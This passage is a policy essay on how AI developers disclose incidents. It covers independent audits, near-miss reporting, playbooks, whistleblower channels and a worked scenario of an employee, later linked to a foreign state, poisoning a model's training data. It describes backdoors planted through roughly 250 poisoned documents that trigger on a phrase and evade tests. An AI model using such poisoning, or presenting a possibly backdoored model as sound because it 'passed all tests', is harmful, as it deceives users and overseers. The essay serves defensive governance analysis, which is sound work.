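A company's reports are still its own account of itself. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that transparency alone can't justify trust, because much of the evidence is legitimately confidential and takes expertise to interpret. They want independent auditors to examine non-public records, interview staff, and review a company again after a serious incident. Boards would see the full report, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

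Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. They accept that the top two levels aren't yet feasible, so an audit in 2026 could have tested a developer's account of an incident but couldn't have proved that the developer was hiding nothing.

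There aren't enough qualified auditors, keeping them independent of the companies they audit is difficult, and the work could turn into box-ticking. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want companies to be allowed to correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Researchers from METR and Redwood lacked part of this protection at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI models, including METR, and may benefit if audits become common. This is a reason to examine how auditors would be chosen and paid, but it doesn't weaken the case against companies checking themselves.

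### Should companies have to report near misses?

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't, as incidents. If an employee corrupts a model's training data but is caught before the model is released, that is a near miss.

In GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, Zaheed Kara recommends requiring companies to report near misses, including those in training and internal use. He also recommends independent investigations of serious near misses and rules on which data developers must preserve. His main example is the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI notified EU authorities about it, but EU rules do not require an outside investigation or make developers share the lessons with each other.

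The Frontier Model Forum prefers voluntary channels for near misses. It argues that broad reporting duties would send officials too many trivial reports, and that short deadlines would make reports unreliable if companies had to explain the cause before they knew it. It also warns that companies will tell each other less if joining an information exchange exposes them to reporting duties. The forum represents the companies that would have to report, but its objection about trivial reports is a good one, given how many harmless test results developers produce. That objection is much weaker for tampering by staff, which ought to be rare.

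Requiring a first report to contain only what the company already knows can address the objection about deadlines. Kara proposes a trial of safe harbours, which protect a company from some of the consequences of reporting, to encourage early and candid reports. A badly designed safe harbour would let a negligent company escape responsibility by confessing quickly, so it should protect only the act of reporting and leave the negligence open to penalties.

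### Playbooks and channels for staff

An incident playbook sets out in advance who does what during an incident. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked playbooks third among AI security measures for cost-effectiveness. Ordinary plans already cover stolen customer data, but there is often no agreed way to detect or repair tampering with a model. The playbook should name someone with the authority to stop a training run, withdraw access to a model or go back to an earlier saved version. Companies could also run practice exercises. At OpenAI in June 2026, the people on call advised letting a test continue after an alert, and an exercise might have shown them why that was risky.

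A playbook can go unused, and a rigid one may not fit the next attack. Any playbook also depends on someone reporting the problem. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced AI* (2024), current and former employees of AI companies asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many risks from AI were not yet illegal.

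Companies worry that such channels will leak trade secrets or be used to pursue grudges. The letter accepted that staff should protect trade secrets, and a recipient outside the company can check an allegation before acting on it. An anonymous reporting line to a manager is less useful, especially if the manager is involved. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI warned him for going to the board, and a written right to do so would at least have made the rules clear.

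### A procedure for deciding

The procedure below draws on these proposals and the earlier cases, and no company or regulator has adopted it as a standard. A developer would answer the questions in order, writing down each answer as it goes.

| Question | What to do with the answer |
|---|---|
| Who must act to be safe? | Tell them first and say what to do, even if the cause is unknown |
| Who can check the account? | Save the records immediately and let someone independent see them |
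| What would an attacker learn? | Withhold those details for as long as they are useful to an attacker |
| How certain are the facts? | Separate what is confirmed, suspected and unknown |
| When is the next update due? | Give a date and keep to it, even if there is little to add |

The order matters because the later answers can limit what a warning contains, but they can't justify withholding it from someone in danger. OpenAI followed this order in November 2025, when it warned staff about a possible attacker before anyone had verified the report.

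A company could answer every question in its own favour, deciding that nobody needs to act or that any detail would help an attacker, so it should record its reasons. An auditor who reads them six months later can ask what the company knew at the time, and managers who expect that question will find it harder to pass off embarrassment as a security concern.

### An employee alters the training data

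Suppose that ten days before releasing a new model, a developer discovers that an employee altered some of its training data. The employee had access for a year, but the company has saved copies of the data only for the past month. The model passes every test, and nobody has questioned the employee yet.

Passing the tests doesn't show that the model is safe, because someone can plant a fault that appears only when a user types a particular phrase. A small amount of altered data doesn't show it either. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that roughly the same number of documents, about 250, could plant a simple fault of this kind in models of very different sizes. The company has no copy of the data from before the employee joined, so it can't retrain from one.

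The public can't use the model yet, so only the staff already using it and any outside testers or customers with early access must act. Staff need to stop using it that day, before any fault spreads to their code or to the next model's training data. The developer should also postpone the release. This need not alert the employee, because a delay no longer points to one cause. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic announced such a pause in November.

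| Audience | Day 1 | Day 15 | Day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | An employee altered data, and the release is on hold | The known extent, the cost of retraining, and who is investigating | The outside reviewer's full report and a decision on the model |
| Staff | Users of the model must stop and keep their records | Someone tampered with training data, with no name given, and how to offer evidence | The findings and the new rules on access |
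| Police | All the evidence, and a question about when to confront the suspect | New evidence, including any sign of accomplices | Anything still needed for a prosecution |
| Regulators | A confidential report that the model may be unsound and nobody is known to be hurt | A list of other models that used the same data | The full review and the repair plan |
| Peer companies | Nothing, unless an outsider or shared supplier seems to be involved | How the employee made the changes and how to look for similar ones | Lessons that apply to their systems |
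| Testers and early customers | Stop using the model, because the company can't vouch for it | Which of their past work to check | The finding, including what is still unknown |
| The public | The release is delayed, with no false reason given | A short notice of the tampering and the date of the next update | The reviewer's summary and what will happen to the model |

California would not require the developer to report this incident to the state, because nobody has been hurt, but the developer can do so voluntarily. It tells almost no one else on day 1, because the suspected employee could destroy evidence. By day 15 investigators should have copied the records and questioned the employee, so the developer can publish a short notice. If the police still need secrecy, they could ask for a delay with a fixed end date.

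The answer changes if the same employee worked on a model already on sale. A hospital using that model would need a warning on day 1, even though the fault might not exist. The company would have to say it had found no evidence of a fault in that model but could not rule one out. Some customers would panic needlessly, but the warning would let others go back to an earlier model for their most sensitive work.

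On day 90 the developer may still be unable to show that the model is sound. A reviewer can confirm how thoroughly the developer looked but can't recover a year of missing copies. If the developer can't retrain from data it trusts, it should cancel the model or limit it to uses where a hidden fault could do little harm. It should tell the public which it chose and why. Saying at release that the model "passed all tests" would be true but badly misleading.

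### When the saboteur works for a foreign state

Suppose that on day 40 the FBI tells the developer that a foreign intelligence service paid the employee. Customers still need the same protection, but the government now has its own reasons to publicize or conceal the attack.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that such sabotage will become an ordinary part of competition between states. The paper argues that no major power could safely let a rival build AI far more capable than people, so a threatened state would interfere, perhaps by secretly spoiling a training run or, in the extreme, by bombing a data centre. It also argues that fear of this response could restrain every side.

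A government might publicise the attack to punish the attacker through sanctions or diplomatic pressure. Gekker and colleagues warn that states may expect few consequences for attacking American AI companies because the United States has never announced how it would respond. Publicity would also alert developers in allied countries, who might have hired people through the same recruiter. If nobody reacts, the attacker may conclude that the sabotage went unnoticed and try it again elsewhere.

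There are also serious reasons for secrecy. Announcing that a spy had ruined a model would let the attacker know that the operation had worked. Gekker and colleagues note that the US government can usually identify who carried out a major cyberattack but finds it harder to prove this in public. The proof might also expose an informant. They add that naming AI systems as strategic targets can advertise both their value and their weakness. A government that publicly accuses another state may also feel obliged to retaliate.

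A developer has some reason to exaggerate a foreign state's role, because a foreign spy is a less embarrassing explanation than poor control over training data and may bring government help. It may also want to hide that role to protect sales abroad. For either reason, the developer shouldn't be the one to decide publicly who was responsible.

Critics of *Superintelligence Strategy* doubt that sabotage would keep the peace. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND question its comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while a saboteur has to act first, with incomplete knowledge of the rival's progress. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), named after the acronym *Superintelligence Strategy* uses for this kind of deterrence, David Abecassis argues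 that deterrence needs a limit both sides can recognise. The main limit suggested in *Superintelligence Strategy*, AI systems improving AI with little human help, is hard to observe from outside.

If the critics are right, publicising sabotage is more dangerous than it seems, because neither government would know which acts the other considered intolerable, and an innocent training failure could look like an attack. The paper's own argument doesn't require publicity, because deterrence has to influence the other state's leaders, and a government can tell them privately that it has discovered the operation and will respond to another.

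It is probably best to disclose the tampering but keep the attribution secret for a limited time. The day 15 notice can remain as it is, because customers need to know that the model may be unsound, regardless of who corrupted it. The FBI can warn other developers about the recruitment method without naming the victim. A senior official outside the company should have to approve the secrecy and renew it every 30 days, much as the US Attorney General can extend a disclosure delay for a listed company.

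Someone should also check the government's account, since officials may want to use an attack to win support for a policy or to hide their failure to prevent it. In the United States, the congressional intelligence committees could examine the evidence in secret. A Chinese developer that discovered American sabotage would face a similar choice, but fewer independent bodies could check its government's account.
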